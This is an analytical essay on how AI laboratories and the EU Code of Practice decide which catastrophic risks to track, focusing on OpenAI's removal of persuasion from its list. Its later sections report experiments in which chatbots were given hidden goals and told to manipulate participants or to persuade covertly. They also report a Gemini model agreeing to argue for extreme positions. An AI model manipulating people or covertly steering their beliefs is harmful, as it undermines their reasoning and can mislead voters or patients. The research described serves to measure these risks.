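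Nobody can estimate *M* well for an unprecedented disaster, and a laboratory that sets it high enough can use the formula to justify listing almost anything. A false listing also does more harm as the list grows, because each new category takes the committee's attention away from the others. A cautious list may also protect people less than it appears to. The National Academies noted that the benefit of conservative risk estimates depends partly on whether risk managers compensate for them when setting standards. A committee that believed half of its list to be false alarms might set its capability thresholds too high.

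### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act on serious risks before the science is certain, say it leads to many needless rules. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by examining the critics' own examples.

They searched the literature for claims of overregulation and health scares, interviewed experts, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They then checked each one against two conditions: a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They looked for this evidence first in reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then in those by national agencies, and otherwise in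 published studies.

Only four cases met both conditions. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, lists how they classified all 88 cases.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
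| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the American responses to swine flu in 1976, to a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight, and to food irradiation.

Swine flu was the most harmful of the four. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill in January 1976 with a strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic occurred, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

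The decision may still have been reasonable. The vaccination programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $220 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the formula recommends it whenever the chance of a pandemic was above

220 ÷ 1,950 ≈ 11%.

This ignores deaths on both sides, but it helps explain why Hansen and Tickner don't regard the programme as an obvious mistake, given what scientists knew at the time. They do criticise how officials handled dissent. Two studies had suggested the virus was mild, and some of the scientists Ford consulted felt he had already decided.

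Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Their review of 88 cases is good evidence that many examples used by critics of regulation were weak. But it can't show how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because most of the cases came from a handful of books and reports by people arguing that regulation had gone too far. Nobody knows how many needless rules went unnoticed, or how many sound ones the critics had no reason to mention.

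The result also depends on the 32 unsettled cases. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false positives, one case in eight was a false positive. If all 32 unsettled cases proved harmless, the share of false positives among the 88 could reach 41%. The definition makes false positives hard to find, since scientists can rarely be confident that something is harmless.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to check the record but objected that the criteria could label nonexistent risks as real. For example, the reviewers had treated assumptions about children swallowing contaminated soil as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin was real, and disputed statistical associations as established causes. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that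 other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that there are few false positives.

The reviewers' figures are also hard to apply to AI laboratories. The reviewers did not count adding a chemical to a list of concern as regulation, so their figures leave out false alarms that led only to a listing. A Tracked Category is closer to the regulations they studied, but a Research Category is closer to the listings they left out.

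### A middle tier

During the swine flu debate, one government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The official record shows little discussion of the idea. Some of those involved reportedly rejected it in private because distributing the vaccine would take too long.

OpenAI's Research Categories are a similar compromise. They take fewer resources than full tracking, so listing a hazard by mistake wastes less, and the company can learn about a hazard before committing to safeguards.

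The compromise works only if OpenAI can act quickly once the signs become clearer. After each periodic review of a Research Category, the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the evidence is strong enough to recommend changing the company's practices or the framework. But OpenAI has set no deadline for these reviews, and apart from the five criteria, it doesn't specify what finding would lead to promotion, so a hazard could stay in the middle tier for years while models became more capable.

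A laboratory could fix this by setting conditions in advance. For long-range autonomy, it might commit to full tracking once a model completed a specified simulated attack without help, or after a serious incident, even if the laboratory's tests were still rough.

### The catch-all clause in European chemicals law

European chemicals law treats near misses differently. Article 57 of REACH (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2006) sets out which chemicals can be "substances of very high concern". Points (a) to (e) cover chemicals that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction; chemicals that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic; and chemicals that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative. A chemical needs to fit only one of these descriptions, though some require several properties at once.

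Point (f) covers chemicals that fit none of the other points. Officials can still list one, case by case, if there is "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern". This goes further than the Stockholm Convention's exception, which lets a committee use other evidence to show that a chemical has a required property but doesn't waive the requirement.

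In *Identification of Substances of Very High Concern (SVHC)*, a report from the European Commission's research service, Quiros Pesudo and Aschberger (2015) describe point (f) as a safety net. To consider whether chemicals that damage the nervous or immune system could qualify, they compared them with chemicals that cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm. They looked mainly at how serious the effects are, whether they are irreversible, and how long they take to appear. They also considered quality of life, the cost to society, and whether scientists can establish a safe concentration.

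Unlike under OpenAI's fifth criterion, a long delay increases concern in this comparison, because people may be exposed for years before anyone notices the damage.

ECHA used point (f) to list n-hexane, a solvent found in some glues, lacquers and primers. Breathing it repeatedly can damage the nerves. German authorities evaluated it from 2012 to 2017. The German competent authority's *Risk Management Option Analysis Conclusion Document* (2024) reported that some consumer products contained up to 5% n-hexane. Estimated exposure from infrequent indoor use exceeded the level the authority considered safe for the nervous system.

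N-hexane did not meet any of points (a) to (e). It was suspected of harming reproduction, but the evidence was too weak for that category. Germany's competent authority thought the severe damage to nerves might justify using point (f) instead. ECHA's committee of member states agreed in December 2025, and the EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA’s Member State Committee December meeting highlights* (2025) called it the first such case for a chemical toxic to the nervous system. ECHA added n-hexane to its list in February 2026.

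Other authorities then relied on ECHA's decision. According to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026), n-hexane meets none of the agency's own criteria for chemicals that companies should phase out, but the agency treats it as one because of the European listing.

One drawback of a catch-all is that companies can't easily predict which chemicals it will cover, and Quiros Pesudo and Aschberger found little guidance on how to judge equivalence. Industry also objected to the n-hexane proposal. Afera's *SVHC consultation on n-hexane*, from the trade association for adhesive tape makers, relayed a warning from solvent producers that customers often reject products containing listed substances even when they are legal. Listing is also only a first step. The German CA pointed out that a later requirement for companies to seek authorisation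 would not cover n-hexane in imported articles, and it also considered a separate restriction on consumer uses.

The process also took about 14 years from the start of Germany's evaluation to the listing, although point (f) had existed throughout. An AI laboratory would have to use a similar clause much faster.

OpenAI could write a clause that let it track a capability that failed a criterion, provided there was good evidence of a danger comparable to those already on the list. Long-range autonomy would be an obvious candidate after the Hugging Face break-in. But the clause would have little effect if the company never chose to use it. Under REACH, a national authority can propose a chemical for listing whether or not its manufacturers agree, while nobody outside OpenAI has an equivalent power over the company's tracked list.

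### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group advises on the list, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI defines leadership here as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

| | Role | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews proposed changes to the framework, assesses models and recommends what to do | Cannot block a decision |
| Leadership | Makes all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk | The board can overrule it |
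| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Oversees the process and can demand reports | Reviews decisions but doesn't make them in the first place |

The leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects that role to rotate. The leadership can also decide without the group taking part, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

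This arrangement is defensible because one person is clearly responsible and a divided committee can't delay an urgent safety measure. But the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, and chooses the people whose advice is supposed to counterbalance those pressures. An adviser who often recommended expensive new categories could lose their place within a year.

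The framework doesn't specify who first rejects a candidate category. But adding or removing a Tracked Category changes the framework, so the advisory group, leadership and board presumably have the same roles. The chief executive or the person they designate therefore answers for an exclusion inside the company, and the board answers for letting it stand.

It is much less clear how either would answer to the public. OpenAI promises to keep internal records of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels, and can report suspected violations of the framework. OpenAI also promises to publish test results, but none of these commitments requires it to tell outsiders which criterion a rejected candidate failed.

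The law fills only part of the gap. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, but a company that leaves a hazard off its list and makes no promise about it elsewhere doesn't violate its framework by ignoring that hazard. The state's definition of catastrophic risk limits what a developer can ignore, but it leaves out most diffuse and slow harms.

### Twelve frameworks compared

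Other companies explain their exclusions even less. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI developers manage risk, scored each of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard).

The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial assessment of governance, another assessed the other three areas, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

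Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

Several of the scores bear directly on exclusions.

| What the framework should contain | OpenAI | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for excluding risks | Above 10% | Only Anthropic and G42 also above 10% |
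| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 0–10% | All 0–10% |
| A committee that advises on risk | 90% | None above 25% |
| Oversight by a board risk committee | 90% | Naver 90%, Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or less |
| A way to challenge management | 50% | G42 and NVIDIA also 50% |
| Internal audit | 0% | Microsoft highest at 50% |

OpenAI's committees are unusually well defined, but they don't have to explain to outsiders why a risk is missing. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for including risks, but point out that neither explains why the excluded categories don't meet them. Companies score even worse on unknown risks. None commits to a process designed to discover kinds of risk that aren't on its list, though Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) could reveal new dangers, and NVIDIA mentions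 testing for "emerging risks".

These scores are based on documents, so they can leave out strong internal practices that a company doesn't publish and include promises that it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's tests and limits), despite having promised to share its evaluation results. They also scored whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was. OpenAI's 90% for its advisory committee therefore doesn't show that the committee has ever changed a decision by the chief executive.

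SaferAI's scoring also involves judgment. Cohere explained in its framework why it had excluded nuclear risks and autonomy, yet it scored no more than 10% for justifying exclusions. An assessor who valued openness more than the strength of the reasons might have scored it higher. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed was replaced in February 2026.

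Even so, the method does not easily explain the low scores for justification, because a public document should contain the reasons for an exclusion. A company could provide them in a page or two. For each serious candidate it rejected, it could state which criterion the candidate failed, what evidence it used, who made the decision and what finding would reopen the question. The board committee would then have a specific decision to review, and outside researchers would know what evidence to look for.

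## Persuasion and manipulation: dropped by one laboratory, listed by another and by law

OpenAI tracked persuasion for 16 months, then removed it in April 2025 without saying publicly which criterion persuasion had failed. Within six months, the European Union made manipulation one of four risks that signatories of its AI code of practice must assess, and Google added manipulation to its own framework.

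Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. A chatbot manipulates a patient if it invents a vaccine shortage to hurry their decision, but not if it persuades them with accurate figures about the vaccine.

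### OpenAI's decision

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model would be rated Critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low in the other three categories. Its *o3-mini System Card* (2025) reported that several of its models argued more persuasively than roughly 80% to 90% of people on a Reddit debating forum.

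Under its own rules at that time, OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards, so a persuasion rating one grade higher would have held up a release.

In version 2, OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph. It said it already banned using its products to manipulate political views, studied how persuasive its models were and investigated misuse. It also argued that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and mentioned its support for state laws and technical standards on labelling the origin of content. It ended by saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

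Severity is the most likely reason, because the same sentence refers to the framework's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI wrote "criteria", in the plural, and didn't say which ones.

The argument about society doesn't match any of the five criteria. It is closest to the fifth, since a harm that society can repair may not be irremediable. But a pandemic also needs a response from the whole of society, and OpenAI tracks biology anyway. It lists contributing to pandemic preparedness among its duties if a model becomes Critical in that category. Labels on content can help people recognise a faked video, but they do little against a chatbot that openly argues for something false.

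### Reactions for and against

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) includes responses from outside experts. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several think tanks, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

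Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group, worried about companies dropping risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. The Medium ratings partly support her concern, but they don't show why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test before release and much less clearly defined than a weapons attack. Persuasion can also be useful. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed.

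Mowshowitz accepted that some of the problem needs a response from society, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from monitoring its own models. He had considered persuasion one of the best things about the 2023 list, since other laboratories had left it out. He pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category. The anonymous researcher's defence doesn't answer that objection, because difficulty of testing is one of OpenAI's reasons for creating a Research Category.

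### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025), Google's main AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified. The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale.

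Google's Critical Capability Levels are its equivalent of OpenAI's thresholds. Google marks the level for manipulation as exploratory and warns that this level may change substantially.

Google has no list of entry conditions like OpenAI's. It considers a wide range of risks, picks the areas where its early research suggests severe harm is most likely, and works out the main foreseeable routes to that harm. It then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need. This lets Google include a hazard while the evidence is still limited, but an outsider who thinks Google has missed a hazard can't point to a criterion that the hazard meets.

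Google expects manipulation to cause harm at a "lower velocity" than other misuse, and thinks society can defend itself to some extent. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, both points would weigh against tracking manipulation at all, but Google counts them only against expensive security for the model's weights. It still recommends the same security level for manipulation as for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

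### Google's tests on people

Google first reported results in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position. Google measured participants' opinions before and after, and offered them the chance to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

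Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not come close to the alert threshold, a warning level that Google sets below the critical one.

A study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. If one model changed 40% of people's minds and the next changed 45%, researchers would need about 1,500 people talking to each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several small improvements in a row could each go undetected, so it helps that Google also compares each model with the flashcards.

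Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the largest effect on beliefs in that comparison was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, their odds were 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9 for the chatbot users, so about 47% of them changed theirs. If only 2% of the readers changed their minds, the same ratio means that about 7% of the chatbot users did.

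Google judged the model to be below its alert threshold, but the model card doesn't give the odds ratio that would trigger an alert. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close 3.6 is to the threshold.

### Nine larger studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google described the method in full in March 2026 and applied it in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, finance and health.

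The researchers assigned about a third of the participants to each of three groups. One group read cards. Another talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. The third talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and that was told not to deceive participants or make up facts.

| Subject | What participants decided | How the chatbot compared with the cards |
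|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Whether to support a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one | Changed more beliefs and led more people to stake a small bonus |
| Health | Which of two invented food supplements they preferred | Reversed more beliefs only when told to manipulate |

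In health, the model without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. This may be because of the model's safety training on health, or because of unusually convincing cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A laboratory that tested only British opinions on public policy, as Google did for its first report, could therefore be wrong about how its model's financial advice would influence people in India.

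The researchers also counted manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about policy. These appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version of the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version, yet the two were usually about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, though this doesn't show that they reduced it.

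Google's threshold is hard to interpret because it is supposed to detect manipulative ability, but the main test measures whether people changed their minds for any reason, including good arguments. The researchers therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy". A model could cross the threshold because it was unusually good at explaining things.

The studies also tested nothing close to severe harm, for ethical reasons. The researchers invented the funds, supplements and charities, told participants so afterwards, and put no more than a few dollars at stake. They tested one person at a time, using only text, and acknowledge that this only partly addresses manipulation of groups or whole societies. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) wrote that Google would next examine audio, video and AI agents, and was looking for ethical ways to test deeply held beliefs.

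Google has since released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced in October. The results for the Gemini 3 models don't show how persuasive Gemini 4 Argon is.

### A listed hazard with weak refusals

Google lists manipulation as a risk category, but its model did worst in an outside test of whether models would agree to persuade people of harmful positions. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to argue for positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without a jailbreak.

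Google's own report is more favourable. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. Both results may be right, because the two tests used different prompts and definitions of harm. Kowal and colleagues also measured whether a model tried to persuade, not whether anyone would have believed it.

Still, the result counts against the assumption that listing a hazard leads to better safeguards. Google's framework requires specific safeguards against manipulation only once a model reaches the critical level, and Google had found that Gemini 3 Pro was below it. OpenAI's ordinary policies apply whatever the model's rating, and they seem to have produced better refusals in this case.

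### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

| Laboratory | Is manipulation on its list? | How it selects risks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, with an exploratory threshold | Areas where its research suggests severe harm is most likely |
| Anthropic | No | Its judgement of which capabilities could lead to catastrophe |
| Meta | No | Routes by which AI could contribute to a catastrophe |
| xAI | Yes | Abilities that could do severe harm through malicious use or loss of control |

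Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. In an earlier version, Anthropic acknowledged the dangers of highly persuasive models but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough to make commitments about it. This is close to saying that persuasion was not measurable.

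Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. Conditions in its predecessor partly inspired OpenAI's criteria, so it is unsurprising that neither company's main list includes persuasion.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does list manipulation, but its published test is weak. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) warns that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could run huge disinformation campaigns or damage society's ability to work out what is true. To test for this, xAI had its model play MakeMeSay, a word game that OpenAI devised. One model tries to get another to say a secret word within 15 turns. It loses if it says the word itself or if its opponent guesses what the word is.

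Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a smaller xAI model, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 had done badly on a particularly simple test, and concluded that it did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model could be bad at MakeMeSay and still be very persuasive to people. Changing someone's mind about immigration requires evidence, patience and an understanding of their concerns, while the game mostly rewards steering a conversation towards a particular word, and the opponent is also a machine.

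xAI tracks manipulation in the sense that it publishes a number for it, while Google has at least measured effects on people. A table that marked both companies as tracking manipulation would hide this important difference.

### How the EU Code builds its list

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, among other duties. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

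The Code creates a list in two ways. First, it names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A company can't remove one of these risks by showing that it fails one of the company's own criteria. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

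Second, signatories must look for other systemic risks, starting with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include harm to mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and damage to democratic processes. Signatories then examine the nature of each risk and its sources, such as a model's abilities, its tendencies or the tools it can use.

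Three characteristics are essential to a systemic risk. It must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Six others contribute to the assessment:

1. The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
2. It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
3. It can develop quickly.
4. It can set off or worsen other harms.
5. It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
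6. A few people or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

A risk does not need all six, which is an important difference from OpenAI's approach. Speed and irreversibility both make a risk more serious, but a slow harm can still qualify because it reaches hundreds of millions of people. This suits diffuse harms much better than OpenAI's criteria do. The weakness is that the company weighs the factors itself and may conclude that only the four compulsory risks are systemic.

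Some members of the European Parliament foresaw this problem. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that these members had objected to a draft that made it voluntary to consider disinformation and harm to democracy. The final text requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, but whether they consider wider damage to democracy depends on what each company finds.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could put the Code into practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary company. The draft covers the four named risks and includes a process for finding others.

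The AI Act also bans certain manipulative AI practices that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Code instead requires developers to consider in advance what a model could enable.

### Manipulation returns to an OpenAI list

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary for the Code, lists the same four risks, so a version of persuasion has been back on an OpenAI list since May 2026. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts.

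The legal duty changed which risks OpenAI lists more than how it measures them. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which has only a heading and a short paragraph that refers to "this risk tier". It also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be for the other three risks, but says its method for manipulation is at an early stage.

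This seems to fall short of the Code, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each of the four compulsory risks and allows other kinds of criteria only for other risks. But the public document is a summary, and the full version that OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. This is fairly convincing for influence operations, because a campaign needs accounts, an audience and a way to spread its messages, none of which is visible in a test of the model. OpenAI can look for and close groups of accounts that produce the same propaganda in several languages.

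Monitoring is less useful when each request looks innocent. A request for a persuasive article about taxes could come from a student, a lobbyist or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI also can't see where customers post the text, and finding an influence campaign after an election doesn't change the votes.

Monitoring can show how people misuse a model, while an experiment can measure how much more persuasive the model is than its predecessor. If the next model is twice as persuasive, OpenAI would want to know before release, when it still has time to prepare its monitors.

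### Is persuasion measurable?

The experiments show that a laboratory can measure persuasion, as OpenAI itself did until 2025.

The harder part of the criterion to meet is that tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. A model's ability to change someone's choice of food supplement is a poor guide to whether it could start a riot. Answering questions about laboratory work is also only indirect evidence that a model could help cause a pandemic, but OpenAI accepts such questions as part of its biology tests. The main difference is that experts can describe the steps from a correct laboratory answer to a weapon, while nobody has a similarly reliable account of how a change of opinion leads to mass deaths.

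Persuasion therefore partly meets this criterion. A laboratory could at least set a warning level, such as outperforming skilled human persuaders, and investigate further when a model reaches it.

### How persuasive current systems are

AI systems have already reached that level in some tests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more important because people often tell a researcher that they have changed their minds without doing anything about it, while giving money is an action, though usually a harmless one.

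Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 participants. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

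This is reassuring about hidden influence, the kind the EU Code focuses on most. But the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so it may have had few chances to argue. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have more effect, though users might also notice what it was doing.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, 3 million of them use the same chatbot, and it causes 1% of those users, or 30,000 people, to switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 60,000 votes, or 0.6% of the total, which is more than the winning margin in some elections.

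However, a one-point change of opinion on an economic policy does not mean that 1% of people will vote differently. Most voters care about several issues and have long-standing loyalties. In a real campaign, the other side would also try to persuade them, perhaps with its own chatbot.

The two experiments measured donations and opinions about policy, so they don't show whether AI persuasion can cause severe harm. They establish that AI can persuade people and that the effect depends heavily on how the AI uses this ability, but not what a hostile government or a violent movement could achieve with it.

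### Plausible and severe

The evidence that propaganda can contribute to mass killing is historical. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a radio station that encouraged the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. He compared villages that could receive its broadcasts with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about a tenth of the violence to the station. At least half a million people died, and a tenth of that toll is far above OpenAI's threshold of thousands.

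A persuasive AI system could therefore plausibly contribute to severe harm. But Rwanda was also in a civil war, and the station had the support of people who were organising the killing. Radio made the violence worse, but it did not create those conditions. An AI system would probably need similar conditions, and OpenAI might reasonably say that it can't predict where they will arise.

Smaller harms are easier to foresee. A chatbot could talk pensioners out of their savings or persuade patients to stop taking their medicine. These harms would reach OpenAI's threshold only if OpenAI counted a very large number of cases together.

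### Net new

An AI system can try to persuade each person in a separate conversation at very low cost. If a campaign wanted a million ten-minute conversations, human canvassers would need about 167,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $3.3 million before training and travel. If an AI system did the same work for ten cents a conversation, the total would be $100,000.

A government or a large political party could have afforded the human version of such a campaign in 2021, but a small extremist group could not. The biggest change may therefore be in who can run one. OpenAI's criterion explicitly covers new threat actors and lower costs, so persuasion should meet it. If AI systems really are more effective than professional canvassers, there are also some campaigns that nobody could have bought in 2021 at any price.

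### Instantaneous or irremediable

People can usually correct a mistaken belief, sometimes with another chatbot's help. Many cases of persuasion are therefore gradual and repairable, and fail the fifth criterion.

Actions that follow from a belief can be much harder to undo than the belief itself. Nobody can reverse a killing, though a court can sometimes order an election to be rerun. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 because of a suspected influence campaign on social media, and the country voted again the following May. The annulment cancelled millions of votes and caused a long political crisis. Few courts would do the same without strong evidence of interference, and covert persuasion through private conversations would leave very little evidence.

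Persuasion would therefore pass if the outcome OpenAI has in mind is mass violence, but probably not if it is a misinformed public. One qualifying risk is enough, so the scenario that best meets the criteria should determine whether persuasion passes.

On the current evidence, I think OpenAI can defend leaving persuasion off the tracked list, because existing tests provide the least information about the scenarios that are severe and irreversible. Leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories is much harder to defend, since those don't require a capability to meet the five criteria. OpenAI says it already studies how persuasive its models are, so adding persuasion there would mainly mean committing to develop threat models and better tests.
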